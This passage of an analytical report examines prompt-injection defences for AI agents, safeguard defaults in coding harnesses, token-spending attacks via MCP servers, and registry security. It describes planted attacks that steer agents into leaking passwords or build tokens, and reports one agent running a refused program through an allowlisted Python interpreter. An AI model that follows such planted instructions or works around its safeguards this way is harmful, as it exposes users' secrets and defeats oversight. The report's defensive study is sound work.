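Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES. When they kept FIDES's variables but turned off its checks, 21 attacks succeeded, because the main model could still open a variable and read the attack.

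This defence requires far more from a framework than spotlighting does. Tools have to label the data they return, tools that take actions need rules, and the framework has to carry the labels through every step and run a second model.

### Guard models and filters

A guard model inspects what goes into and out of an agent without changing the agent itself. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit from Meta that combines three guards. PromptGuard 2 is a small model that classifies incoming text as an attack or not. Agent Alignment Checks, which are still experimental, use a larger model to read the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's goal. CodeShield scans the code that the agent writes for insecure patterns. Developers can add their own rules as text patterns or prompts.

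To support a defence like LlamaFirewall, a framework only has to let outside code examine messages and stop them. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that LlamaFirewall works with any system that lets developers add security mechanisms.

False alarms are the main difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that PromptGuard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day and 10 of them contain an attack. The guard would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 100 harmless documents, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. If each alarm stops a task, users will soon want to turn the guard off.

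### Isolated execution with limited permissions

Isolation limits what an agent can do when its model is fooled. The framework runs the agent's tools in a separate process or container, the developer lists the folders and network addresses they may use, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. The technique is old and has no single founding paper. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes two versions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can restrict file and network access through the operating system, and OpenClaw can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session.

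Isolation can't stop an agent from misusing what it legitimately has. An agent that holds a password and can reach the internet can send the password to an attacker from inside its container. A separate program can prevent this by holding the password and making the network call itself, leaving the agent to choose only from a fixed list of calls. McKerchar found no single project that provides this whole arrangement. The fixed list also requires somebody to define every call in advance, and the agent can't explore an unfamiliar service.

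### Dates and defaults

| Defence | Research published | First code | First framework release found | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | March 2024 | Example prompts in the paper | None; a preview in a hosted Microsoft service | No |
| CaMeL | March 2025 | Not established | None | – |
| FIDES | May 2025 | A tutorial, linked in the paper | Microsoft Agent Framework 1.3.0, announced 20 May 2026 | No |
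| LlamaFirewall | April 2025 | Open-source toolkit, released with the paper | Not established | Developers add it themselves |
| Isolated execution | No single paper | – | Available in Claude Code and OpenClaw; first release not dated | No |

Spotlighting has spread mainly within Microsoft, which invented it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists it among the company's own defences. Developers can also enable it, as a preview, in Prompt Shields, a filter in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft describes this version as transforming untrusted text, but the sample reply in its announcement lists detected attacks with risk ratings. The original method does not detect attacks, so Microsoft may have added a classifier to the hosted version or may be using the name more broadly.

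Someone outside Microsoft has published an npm package, *Spotlighting via Data Marking*, that implements two of the three versions of spotlighting. A web search found no mention of spotlighting in the release notes of LangChain, LlamaIndex, AutoGen or Semantic Kernel. The search did not cover pull requests, where maintainers may have discussed and rejected the idea.

FIDES went from paper to framework in about a year, all within Microsoft. Shruti Tople, one of the paper's researchers, co-wrote the company's announcement, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft labels the feature experimental, and developers have to attach it to each agent. The documentation lists only a Python version, with a .NET version to follow. Because the work stayed within one company, a year is probably close to the best case and a poor guide to how long an unrelated group of maintainers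 would need.

McKerchar writes that no mainstream harness has adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI. But Microsoft reports that GitHub Copilot CLI has experimental support for FIDES-style labels if users set a special flag. Both accounts can be true if McKerchar wrote first or doesn't count hidden features. McKerchar's statement is the only evidence that none of these harnesses has adopted CaMeL itself, and the projects' pull requests might contain unfinished attempts.

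There is less evidence about the adoption of LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta uses it in production but name no independent framework that includes it. Finding out whether any do would require searching the frameworks' release notes and pull requests.

Isolation is the most widely available of the four. McKerchar finds some form of it in most harnesses, though it is often off by default. Frameworks are still adding controls. Version 1.26.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework, the last release before the November attack, added adjustable limits for code that runs in Hyperlight, a tool for small virtual machines, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

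### What Microsoft's framework keeps of FIDES

FIDES is the best case for judging fidelity, because the paper states exactly what it guarantees. The property is "explicit secrecy". Take two sets of stored data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public but may contain different secrets. If the agent carries out the same steps on both, the public results must also agree:

d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

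Here g is the combined effect of the steps, and =ₗ means "agree on all public data". The guarantee doesn't cover which steps the agent chooses, so an outsider who sees the order of the tool calls might still infer something about a secret. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too much useful work. To stop prompt injection, they add a rule that consequential tools run only when trusted text led to the call.

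All of this depends on correct labels and suitable rules. The researchers also assume that the user's messages, the developers' instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. For tool descriptions, this is doubtful when an agent connects to MCP servers, since anyone can publish a server and write its descriptions.

| | FIDES paper | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Outside the model, before each tool call | The same |
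| Secrecy labels | Public or secret, or a list of permitted readers | Public, private or user identity |
| Rules for separate parts of a call | Yes, such as a trusted recipient with an untrusted message | Rules apply to the whole tool |
| Yes-or-no answers from the second model | A rule can let the main model act on them | Still planned |
| When a call breaks a rule | The framework refuses it | The framework refuses it, or asks the user if the developer chooses |

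The framework keeps the defence's central mechanism. Even if an attacker's text misleads the model, the model can't run a protected tool, provided that the labels are correct and the framework is set to block the call.

Much of the loss is in precision. With only three secrecy levels, both of Alex's emails would be "private". If the email tool accepts private material, the framework lets the sales figures go to Marco. If the tool accepts only public material, Alex's agent can't send the figures even to Priya, who wrote them. Precision may improve, since Microsoft's experimental gateway for MCP servers supports lists of readers.

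The lack of yes-or-no answers in Agent Framework also blocks some ordinary tasks. In the paper, an agent can ask the second model whether any email requests a meeting and then act on a bare "yes", which is too short to carry an instruction. Agent Framework treats the answer as untrusted text, so a calendar tool that rejects untrusted material stays blocked. Costa and colleagues didn't use this feature in their own tests, so its absence from Agent Framework doesn't undermine their benchmark results.

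The most serious risk is that a developer forgets to label a tool. Microsoft warned in its May announcement that the framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Its documentation gives the default for such a tool's output as untrusted and public, which is safer and may be a later change. Both defaults are risky for secrets because they treat the output as public. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads bug reports, and an attacker's report tells it to post a file of passwords as a public comment. The framework blocks the comment because the file tool labels its contents private. Without that label, the secrecy rule would let the passwords through, and only a separate rule against untrusted text could stop them.

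Microsoft's examples also turn on the option to ask the user to approve calls that the framework refuses by default. A developer who copies an example gets a safeguard that depends on someone reading each request carefully. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and start approving them.

### Why adoption is slow

The engineering work required is a good explanation for the limited adoption of FIDES and CaMeL. For each MCP server connected to Microsoft's gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels through the tool, and write or choose a rule for it. A server with 20 tools requires 60 of these small tasks, and someone has to revisit them when the tools change. The benefit also depends on other projects, because a framework that can process labels gains little from servers that don't send them, and server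 developers have little reason to add labels that few frameworks read. GitHub's MCP server now sends labels, but only to users who turn them on in its settings.

Implementation effort can't explain why spotlighting appears to have stalled. A developer could add datamarking in an afternoon, yet after more than two years the search of four frameworks' release notes found no sign of it. Doubts about its benefit are a better explanation. The original tests used models from 2023 and one kind of attack, whereas real attackers adapt to the defence they face. McKerchar cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human testers got past all 12 defences they tried. Spotlighting is also so simple that maintainers may reasonably leave it to the developers who write the prompts.

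FIDES's perfect score also needs some caution. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Operators don't have a list of attacks to work from, so they have to guess where attackers will write. The score shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary developers will label data correctly.

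How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness also matters. With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of AgentDojo's tasks, averaged over the four settings, while FIDES with its checks completed about 50%. Some of those failures occurred because the model confused variable names. OpenAI's o1 did considerably better, and current models are stronger still, so the gap is probably smaller now. A better model won't fix other failures, because they result from the defence working as intended. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Lost function is also the most likely reason that isolation so often stays off, even though maintainers have already built it.

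Guard models have a different problem, which is that the best ones are tailored to a particular product. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber built for its customer-facing agents. The guard compares each request with a description of what the agent is for. On the paper's benchmark, a general-purpose guard approved 25.0% of the cases it should have blocked, compared with 4.7% for Uber's. The benchmark includes harmless off-topic requests and leaves out attacks hidden in documents, so the results are weak evidence about prompt injection from outside. But they suggest that a framework's maintainers can supply only the weaker, general version. Someone at each company has to write the description and update it whenever the agent's tools or prompts change. Every check also makes the user wait, since the agent can't start until the guard has finished.

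Code that others can't reuse is probably the least important reason that defences from research fail to spread. The code published with the FIDES paper was a tutorial with instructions the researchers had tuned by hand for GPT-4o, so Microsoft's engineers still had much to build. LlamaFirewall was released as a working toolkit, so unusable code would not explain any difficulty in finding independent frameworks that include it.

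### The maintainer's case for waiting

A maintainer who reads these papers has sound reasons not to act yet. A feature is hard to remove once users depend on it, and the design of this one is still unsettled. In its announcement, Microsoft asked users whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted and whether one untrusted document should restrict the rest of a session. It invited answers in the project's repository, which Microsoft took offline after the November attack.

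There is no shared format for labels either. Microsoft plans to propose one for MCP, so a framework that invents its own now may force tool developers to do the work twice.

Many users wouldn't benefit. Microsoft advises against FIDES for agents that read only trusted material or have no tools that could do harm, and every check adds some delay. A defence that users trust too much can also be worse than none. A developer might connect an agent to live payments because they were promised protection, and one wrongly labelled tool could then lead to damage that wouldn't otherwise have been possible. PALChain's maintainer had a similar worry when refusing to claim that a filter stopped all attacks.

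These are better reasons for leaving a defence off by default than for leaving it out of a framework. FIDES is an experimental module, so it doesn't affect people who don't use it. Its documentation describes a trial mode in which the framework tracks the labels but blocks nothing, so that developers can see which calls the rules would have stopped. Uber ran its guard in a similar way before letting it block anything. Such trials could give maintainers evidence from real agents, which the papers lack, of how often the rules interfere with legitimate tasks.

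Frameworks have the least reason to wait before adopting isolation. The technique is old, its limits are well known, and it doesn't depend on labels or a shared format. OpenClaw's containers are "not a perfect security boundary", according to its documentation, but they still limit what a fooled agent can reach.

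## Which safeguards are built in and switched on

Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten mechanisms, including network isolation and path restriction, which together make up most of a sandbox. They examined each harness as it stood at the end of August 2026. Open-source projects needed at least 1,000 GitHub stars and some maintenance within the past year to be included. The sample therefore leaves out little-used and abandoned tools, which probably have fewer safeguards.

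| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Lets the agent act without asking the user to confirm |
| Network isolation | Blocks outgoing connections, or allows only approved addresses |
| Command allowlist | Runs listed commands and refuses or asks about the rest |
| Command denylist | Blocks commands or patterns known to be dangerous |
| MCP permissions | Limits which MCP servers and tools the agent may use |
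| Prompt-injection filtering | Flags or removes instructions in material from outside |
| Path restriction | Limits reading or writing to chosen folders |
| Read-only mode | Lets the agent inspect files and plan without changing anything |
| Audit logging | Records what the agent did for later review |
| Project trust | Holds back a project's own settings and instructions until the user trusts the project |

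### Four hundred ratings

Two researchers and three language models independently rated every mechanism in every harness, using official documentation, command-line help and, where they had it, source code. The possible ratings were always on, on unless turned off, opt-in, absent and unknown. The raters did not mark a mechanism as absent just because the documentation didn't mention it. At least three of the five raters agreed on 382 of the 400 ratings, and three researchers settled the other 18 together.

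The two human raters agreed closely, scoring 0.911 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the three models scored 0.669. Both scores exclude the "unknown" ratings, so they don't measure how often the raters disagreed about whether there was enough evidence to decide.

Of the 400 ratings, 205 confirm that a mechanism exists, 83 confirm that it is absent, and 112 are unresolved. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53%) are opt-in, 64 are on by default but can be turned off, and 32 are always on.

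The opt-in share should exclude auto-approve, which removes a protection and is therefore safer left off. Of the 30 harnesses confirmed to have it, 26 leave it off by default, while four, including Goose and OpenHands, approve actions automatically from the start. Excluding auto-approve leaves 175 implementations, of which 83 (47%) are opt-in and 92 are on by default.

Read-only mode also inflates the opt-in share. It is opt-in in 30 of the 31 harnesses that have it, but people install coding agents to change code, so few maintainers would turn it on by default. Excluding it too leaves 144 safeguards, of which 53 (37%) are opt-in. Maintainers have therefore switched on most of the built-in safeguards that could reasonably be on all the time.

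Audit logging is on by default in 20 of the 22 harnesses confirmed to have it. Logging is easy to leave on because it doesn't block anything, although a log helps only if somebody reads it. MCP permissions are on by default in 22 of the 29 harnesses confirmed to have them. Prompt-injection filtering is confirmed in four harnesses: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, gptme and Goose. It is absent in 13 and unknown in 23, so the true number could be from 4 to 27.

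### Comparing open and closed products

Zhu and colleagues rated 13 closed harnesses in addition to the 27 open-source ones. They count Claude Code as open because they could read an unofficial copy of its code recovered from an npm package. "Open" here therefore means that the code was available to read, not necessarily that the developer published it under an open-source licence.

More than half of the ratings for closed products are unknown (69 of 130), compared with 16% for open ones (43 of 270). Most raters agreed that a mechanism was missing in only one of the 130 closed-product ratings, which was for network isolation in Warp. Missing features are hard to confirm without the source code, because manuals seldom list what a product lacks. This may explain most of the difference in the settled ratings, where closed products have about 98% of the mechanisms and open ones have about 64%.

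Closed products have between 46% and 99% of the mechanisms, and open ones between 54% and 70%, depending on whether every unknown is counted as absent or present. These ranges overlap too much to show which group is better protected, but the ratings do show that outsiders can check open products far more easily.

### What developers publish about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what buyers could learn from information developers had published about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. The team did not test the agents. Each agent has eight fields for safety information, such as guardrails, sandboxing, internal evaluations and outside testing, and the team found no information for 135 of the 240 fields. It gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

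Seven of the 30 agents have an open-source framework or harness: Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER. The entries for four of them range from detailed to almost empty:

| | Codex | Gemini CLI | Browser Use | MobileAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Model safety training, and monitoring for misuse | User approval for commands and edits; a restricted mode in untrusted folders | None found | None found |
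| Sandbox | On by default | Documented | Recommended but not required | Available through Alibaba's documentation for a related product |
| Safety evaluations | Published for the agent itself | Published for the underlying models | None found | None found |
| Outside testing | Yes, by the security firm Irregular | None found | None found | None found |

The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry draws on an addendum to OpenAI's system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model or product. Only four of the Index's 30 agents had their own system card. The *Gemini CLI* entry refers readers to tests of Google's models, which provide little information about the harness. The *Browser Use* entry lists an active route for reporting flaws through GitHub, but the Index's team found no evaluations. The *mobile agent* entry, which covers MobileAgent, lists no evaluations or outside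 testing.

In these entries, "none found" means the team found no public information. Browser Use may have safeguards that its developers never described, and someone could check because the code is open. But most users will not read the code before choosing an agent, so for them an undocumented safeguard is almost as hard to compare as a missing one.

The Index covers ready-to-use agents and excludes development frameworks, so it has no entries for LangChain or CrewAI. Developers who build on those libraries have no similar table to consult.

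Even published information can mislead if it is out of date. According to the Codex entry, the program starts in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder. Zhu and colleagues' raters, working from a version eight months newer, all marked read-only mode as opt-in. OpenAI may have changed the default in between, or the raters may have counted the starting restriction under project trust, which they found on by default. To avoid such confusion, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers publish a description of each mechanism for each version and that harnesses display the settings in force.

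### Testing safeguards with planted attacks

A safeguard can be switched on and still fail, so Zhu and colleagues also tested nine of the ten mechanisms, leaving out audit logging because it doesn't change what happens during a task. Their benchmark, HarnessSecurity-Bench, has 23 coding tasks with attacks planted in the files, tools and services the agent uses.

In one task, the user asks for a program that retries failed jobs after a delay. The project's maintenance notes falsely list emptying the job queue as a necessary step, and other material includes a request for the agent to send a secret build token to an outside address. One set of checks tests whether the agent did what the user wanted, and a separate set tests whether each attack took effect. The checks use files, databases and network records, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have done the work or refused the attack.

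The team ran 2,500 trials on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, all using the same model, GLM-5.2. They ran each task ten times with each setting. Where a harness allowed it, they compared results with a mechanism on and off, keeping the other security settings unchanged. The table shows the share of checks passed in those comparisons and how many of the harnesses with each mechanism leave it off by default.

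| Mechanism | Opt-in | Task success, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | 26 of 30 | 77.1% → 95.4% | 29.2% → 95.6% |
| Read-only mode | 30 of 31 | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| Network isolation | 11 of 15 | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Project trust | 2 of 13 | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Prompt-injection filtering | 1 of 4 | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |
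| Command allowlist | 16 of 17 | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| Path restriction | 4 of 18 | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
| MCP permissions | 7 of 29 | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
| Command denylist | 9 of 21 | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |

The opt-in counts for network isolation, project trust, path restriction and the two command lists come from the five raters' majority votes and leave out a few cases where the raters split. Every trial included an attack, so the attack figures apply only when one is present and don't measure how often users encounter one.

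The rows also can't be ranked, because each mechanism had its own two to four tasks. Running a task ten times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies but doesn't test it on new kinds of work. The team chose six open-source harnesses with at most one absent or unknown rating, so they were among the best equipped. With a different model, the agents might have resisted more or fewer of the attacks.

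### What users gain and lose

Auto-approve raised task success by 18.3 percentage points and attack success by 66.4 points. When auto-approve was off, a second language model decided each permission request in place of the user. The figures therefore depend on that model's decisions, which may differ from a person's.

Requiring permission does not have to make an agent much worse at its tasks. In Gemini CLI, the reviewing model let through only 3.3% of the attacks while the agent still passed 94.6% of the task checks, so turning on auto-approve barely improved task performance. In Qwen Code, the reviewer blocked every attack, but the agent passed only half of the task checks. In Codex, 81.7% of attacks succeeded even with approvals on, probably because Codex asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond its sandbox, so many harmful actions inside the sandbox never reached the reviewer.

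Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but reduced task success by 24.5 percentage points. In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry, and the installation also triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. With the network blocked, Claude Code could neither install the package nor send the data. For Claude Code, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero, and task success fell from 96% to 76%. Across all six harnesses, 161 of the 162 extra failures were in steps that needed the network, while the results of checks on the local code hardly changed. An operator whose agent works only on local files would therefore lose much less task success than the average suggests.

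Read-only mode had the worst trade-off in the table. It stopped 9 of the 10 attacks that otherwise succeeded, but agents failed 367 more task checks, 347 of which required them to save a change. The mode makes sense when a user is asking questions about unfamiliar code and doesn't want any changes.

Some protections did not reduce task success because the attack itself was making tasks fail. Without a command denylist, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot followed planted instructions and copied a secret signing key into a report, which made the report fail its checks. With the denylist on, they produced a clean report. This accounts for about half of the improvement in task success.

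With command allowlists on, the six harnesses together sent the model 79 million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), compared with 35 million without them. Claude Code accounted for most of the increase. The other five used about 50% more tokens, perhaps because agents kept looking for other ways to do what the harness had blocked. Many of these tokens were repeats, which providers charge for at a lower rate, so the bill would have risen proportionally less than the number of tokens.

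### Why a safeguard stays off

The measured effects on task success plausibly explain many of the defaults. Read-only mode and network isolation reduced task success the most, and maintainers usually leave both off. Path restriction and MCP permissions did not reduce it overall and are usually on. A restriction hinders the user in every task it affects but helps only during an attack.

A rough calculation shows how rare attacks can be before a restriction stops being worthwhile. Suppose it lowers task success by *c* and attack success by *b*, and an attack does *L* times as much damage as a failed task. Turning the restriction on is worth it if the share of tasks containing an attack, *q*, satisfies

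q > c / (b × L)

If an attack does 100 times as much damage as a failed task (an invented figure), network isolation does more good than harm when more than about one in 230 tasks contains an attack (24.5 / 5,630). The threshold is about one in 3,200 for a command allowlist and about one in 22 for read-only mode. A maintainer who believes that most users will never meet an attack can reasonably leave network isolation off, but that default would be a poor choice for an agent that reads bug reports from strangers all day.

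The command allowlist is opt-in in 16 of 17 harnesses, although it lowered the benchmark score by only 1.5 points, so lost function can't explain why it is usually off. The likely reason is that the list takes work to write. The benchmark's designers knew which commands each task needed, but a maintainer can't know this for every user's project. Project trust is another exception, because it is usually on even though it lowered the score by 20 points. That whole drop came from Gemini CLI, which refused to start in a folder marked as untrusted. The other four harnesses in the comparison completed every task with the setting on.

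These explanations are guesses, since Zhu and colleagues didn't ask the maintainers why they chose their defaults. They also didn't measure how many users change them. Auto-approve is the most worrying case because it is off by default in most harnesses, but users have an obvious reason to turn it on.

### The same safeguard in different harnesses

The same mechanism can give two harnesses very different protection. Turning on path restriction cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot always restrict paths, yet attacks still succeeded in 95% of checks on Gemini CLI and 90% on Copilot. The attacks relied on helper programs that changed files outside the permitted folders, so the weaker restrictions probably covered the harness's own file tools but not every program the agent could start.

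Command allowlists varied almost as much. They reduced attack success to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only to 95.0% in gptme. Even in Qwen Code, the harness once refused to run a harmful checking program, and the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the allowlist. Denylists are generally no more reliable. The security company Adversa AI found incomplete command filters in 10 of the 11 open-source agents it surveyed, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

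The only paired test of prompt-injection filtering was in gptme, where 14 of 60 attacks succeeded with the filter on and 16 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter looks for typical attack phrases, but the planted instructions read like ordinary workflow steps.

The count of 205 confirmed mechanisms therefore overstates how much protection users have. A rating records that a restriction exists and how it is turned on, but only a test can show whether it covers every route to what it protects. Maintainers who want users to rely on a default would need to repeat that test after each change to the tools.

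### Spending limits in MCP servers

The ten mechanisms don't include limits on how much an agent can spend. An attacker who controls a tool can run up a user's bill without stealing anything, by returning long results and prompting the agent to ask for more. Many programs include every result in all later prompts, so the user pays for the same text repeatedly. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each result adds *T*, then *N* calls to the model use

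N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens for each, ten calls use 55,000 tokens and twenty use 210,000, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the amount.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks, then searched public MCP repositories for limits that would contain them, namely limits on the size of a prompt, how fast it grows, repeated tool calls, and total cost. Their most expensive attacked session would have cost $3.40 at list prices, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions. One such session is a nuisance, but a company whose agents run thousands of sessions a day could lose a lot of money.

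The researchers quickly scanned 3,830 repositories and found safeguards they could verify in 71 of them (1.9%). They then picked 100 repositories at random and searched all the code in the 95 that were still public. They found safeguards in 17 of those 95 (17.9%).

The quick scan found few safeguards because it covered only the files that the team had already collected, typically one per repository, while the audited repositories had a median of 26 code files. The scan missed the safeguard in 16 of the 17 audited repositories that had one. It therefore found a safeguard in only about 1% of the audited repositories, which is close to its result for the whole collection. If the audited sample is typical, roughly 690 of the 3,830 repositories have some limit, although chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 440 to 1,030.

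Even by the higher figure, more than four in five repositories have no verified limit. Only one of the 95 limited cost, and none had all four kinds of limit. The audit would not have found limits that operators set when they deploy a server, so the share of running servers with some protection may be higher.

Spending limits can also interrupt legitimate work. When the team capped consecutive tool calls at five, the cap stopped all 60 of its longer test workflows at the sixth step. Applying the cap only when the conversation was growing abnormally interrupted none of them, and together with the other three limits it still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The team designed this version using the same 60 workflows, so it may do less well on new ones. In a separate test of 24 tasks with a fixed budget of 10 cents, the agent finished 13 and ran out of money on 9 others after completing nine-tenths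 of the work. Stopping that late wastes nearly everything the user has spent, which gives maintainers good reason not to set the same limit for everybody.

An MCP server may also be the wrong place for most of these limits. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's official Python toolkit, who closed the report. They replied that the host application has to limit how tool results return to the model and that their toolkit doesn't send results back. The maintainers are right about where the cost arises, and the researchers also recommend putting the limits in the host. A server can keep its own answers short, but it has no access to the user's budget or the other tools in the conversation. The missing limits in 78 of the 95 repositories are therefore weak evidence of neglect by server developers. The researchers also reported the problem to LangChain and LlamaIndex,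 whose frameworks can do the host's part of the work. Those reports were still under review when the paper came out.

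## What registries, foundations and funders can change

A safeguard that each project must adopt separately can stall while maintainers disagree about who is responsible for it, as they did over spending limits. Some organisations can change the conditions for thousands of projects at once.

| Who | What they can change | Stages it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Package registries and code hosts | Login rules, publishing methods, warnings and update requests | Reported, released, taken up by dependents |
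| Hosting platforms | The settings a server starts with | Installed, left on |
| Protocol owners | The specification and the official libraries | Built, taken up by dependents |
| Foundations | Conditions for hosted projects, and shared response teams | Reported, accepted, built |
| Funders | Maintainers' training and paid time | Accepted, built, released |

### Logins and publishing

PyPI has required two-factor login since 1 January 2024, so maintainers need a second proof of identity as well as a password. An attacker with a fake login page can trick someone into entering a six-digit code, but a security key works only on the real site. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had a second factor that resists this trick, according to PyPI (2025).

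Two-factor authentication doesn't protect publishing tokens, because build systems use them without a person present. In 2023, PyPI launched an alternative called trusted publishing. A maintainer links the project to its build platform once, and PyPI then accepts releases from that platform without a long-lived token. More than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing, and it accounted for over 20% of the files uploaded in 2025. It would probably have prevented the attack on pantheon-agents, which relied on a stolen token.

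Trusted publishing doesn't stop an attacker who gets control of the build itself. Attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, even though the project used trusted publishing. The project also had attestations, which are signed records of where and how a file was built, and these helped responders trace what the attackers had done, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*.

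Projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub build step produce signed attestations by default, according to the signing project Sigstore. In 2025, 17% of PyPI uploads had an attestation. If all of these came through trusted publishing, up to 85% of trusted-publishing uploads had one, a high share for something most maintainers probably never thought about. But an attestation protects users only if someone checks it before installing the file.

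All these figures measure adoption. A count of hijacked projects before and after the rules changed would be better evidence, but PyPI's review of 2025 doesn't include one. It reports that staff dealt with 66% of malware reports within 4 hours and 92% within 24. These response times support a short waiting period for new releases.

Much of the work falls on the registry. PyPI's staff resolved 2,221 account recovery requests in 2025. PyPI doesn't break these down by cause, but people who lost a phone or security key probably made many of them. If each request took half an hour, which is an assumed figure, they would take one person about seven months. Trusted publishing requires a supported build platform, so maintainers who build releases on their own computers have to move to one or keep using a token.

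### Warnings and update requests

Registries and code hosts can also make it easier to report flaws and pass on fixes. GitHub offers maintainers free code scanning, dependency alerts and checks for leaked passwords. Over 280,000 maintainers are eligible, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, but that figure doesn't measure how many use the tools.

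Sending projects update requests by default helps only partly. According to studies that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accept most automated security updates, but most projects still keep outdated dependencies.

GitHub could go further by turning on private vulnerability reporting by default. Padilla had to open public issues for MCP servers whose owners had not enabled it. Setup would take active maintainers almost no effort, but the change would make it easier to send them bad reports, and it wouldn't help where nobody reads the messages.

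PyPI now lets maintainers mark abandoned packages as archived. This warning is useful if update tools pass it on, but maintainers have to add it before they leave. People also ignore such labels, as they did with Anthropic's deprecated Postgres server.

### Secure settings from the hosting platform

Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers, requires a login for every server it hosts. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 56 of these servers, and none let a user list its tools without logging in. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 7 did (35%). That sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%, but the difference from Smithery is too large to be due to chance.

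Sohail cautions that careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery. That can't fully explain the result, because the platform applies the login whether or not a developer asks for it.

There are two drawbacks. Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 servers, so one failure there could cut off most of them. That share overstates how concentrated MCP servers are in general, because Sohail tried 150 servers from Smithery's directory and only 29 from the official one. The login requirement also keeps out researchers who scan servers for malicious tool descriptions. Sohail could scan only seven servers and found nothing wrong with them. A platform that requires logins should therefore check the tools itself or give outside researchers access.

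### Changing the MCP specification

MCP's maintainers can write a safeguard into the rules for every client and server, but they depend on developers to follow those rules. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how quickly servers adopt rule changes by sending test requests to 1,000 randomly chosen entries in the official MCP registry in October and November 2026. The table compares the November counts with the login rules described in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) and Model Context Protocol (2026).

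| Version | What it changed about logins | Servers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login requirement | 17 |
| March 2025 | Web logins must use OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access to an account | 103 |
| June 2025 | Servers must check that a login token was meant for them | 65 |
| November 2025 | A safer way for clients to identify themselves becomes the preferred one | 338 |
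| July 2026 | Clients must check which login service they are dealing with | 149 |

The counts include only servers that answered without a login, and 123 servers are counted twice because they support both the July version and an older one. The older kind of request asked for the November 2025 version. Of the 523 servers that accepted this kind of request, 185 (35%) replied with an earlier version, although the November version was nearly a year old by then.

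The July revision is harder to adopt because it removes the opening exchange between client and server. Among servers whose version Wang and colleagues could observe, the share supporting only the old method fell from 79.7% in October to 72.9% in November. Of the 422 old-method servers they could follow through both months, 27 had added the new method. Sixteen of those 27 were under a single domain, so one operator had probably updated them together. If servers kept adding the new method at that monthly rate, half would have it after about ten months. Excluding that domain, 11 of 406 servers added it, and at that rate reaching half would take about two years.

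Several large companies and library developers supported the new version of MCP in the first week, but most servers already running had not switched to it four months later. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, wrote that "the ecosystem adopted it almost immediately", which is a fair description of the companies and developers but not of those servers.

These counts are only a rough guide to how fast a security rule would spread. A small extra check might spread faster than the July revision, which requires developers to rewrite working code. Wang and colleagues also didn't test whether servers followed the new login rules.

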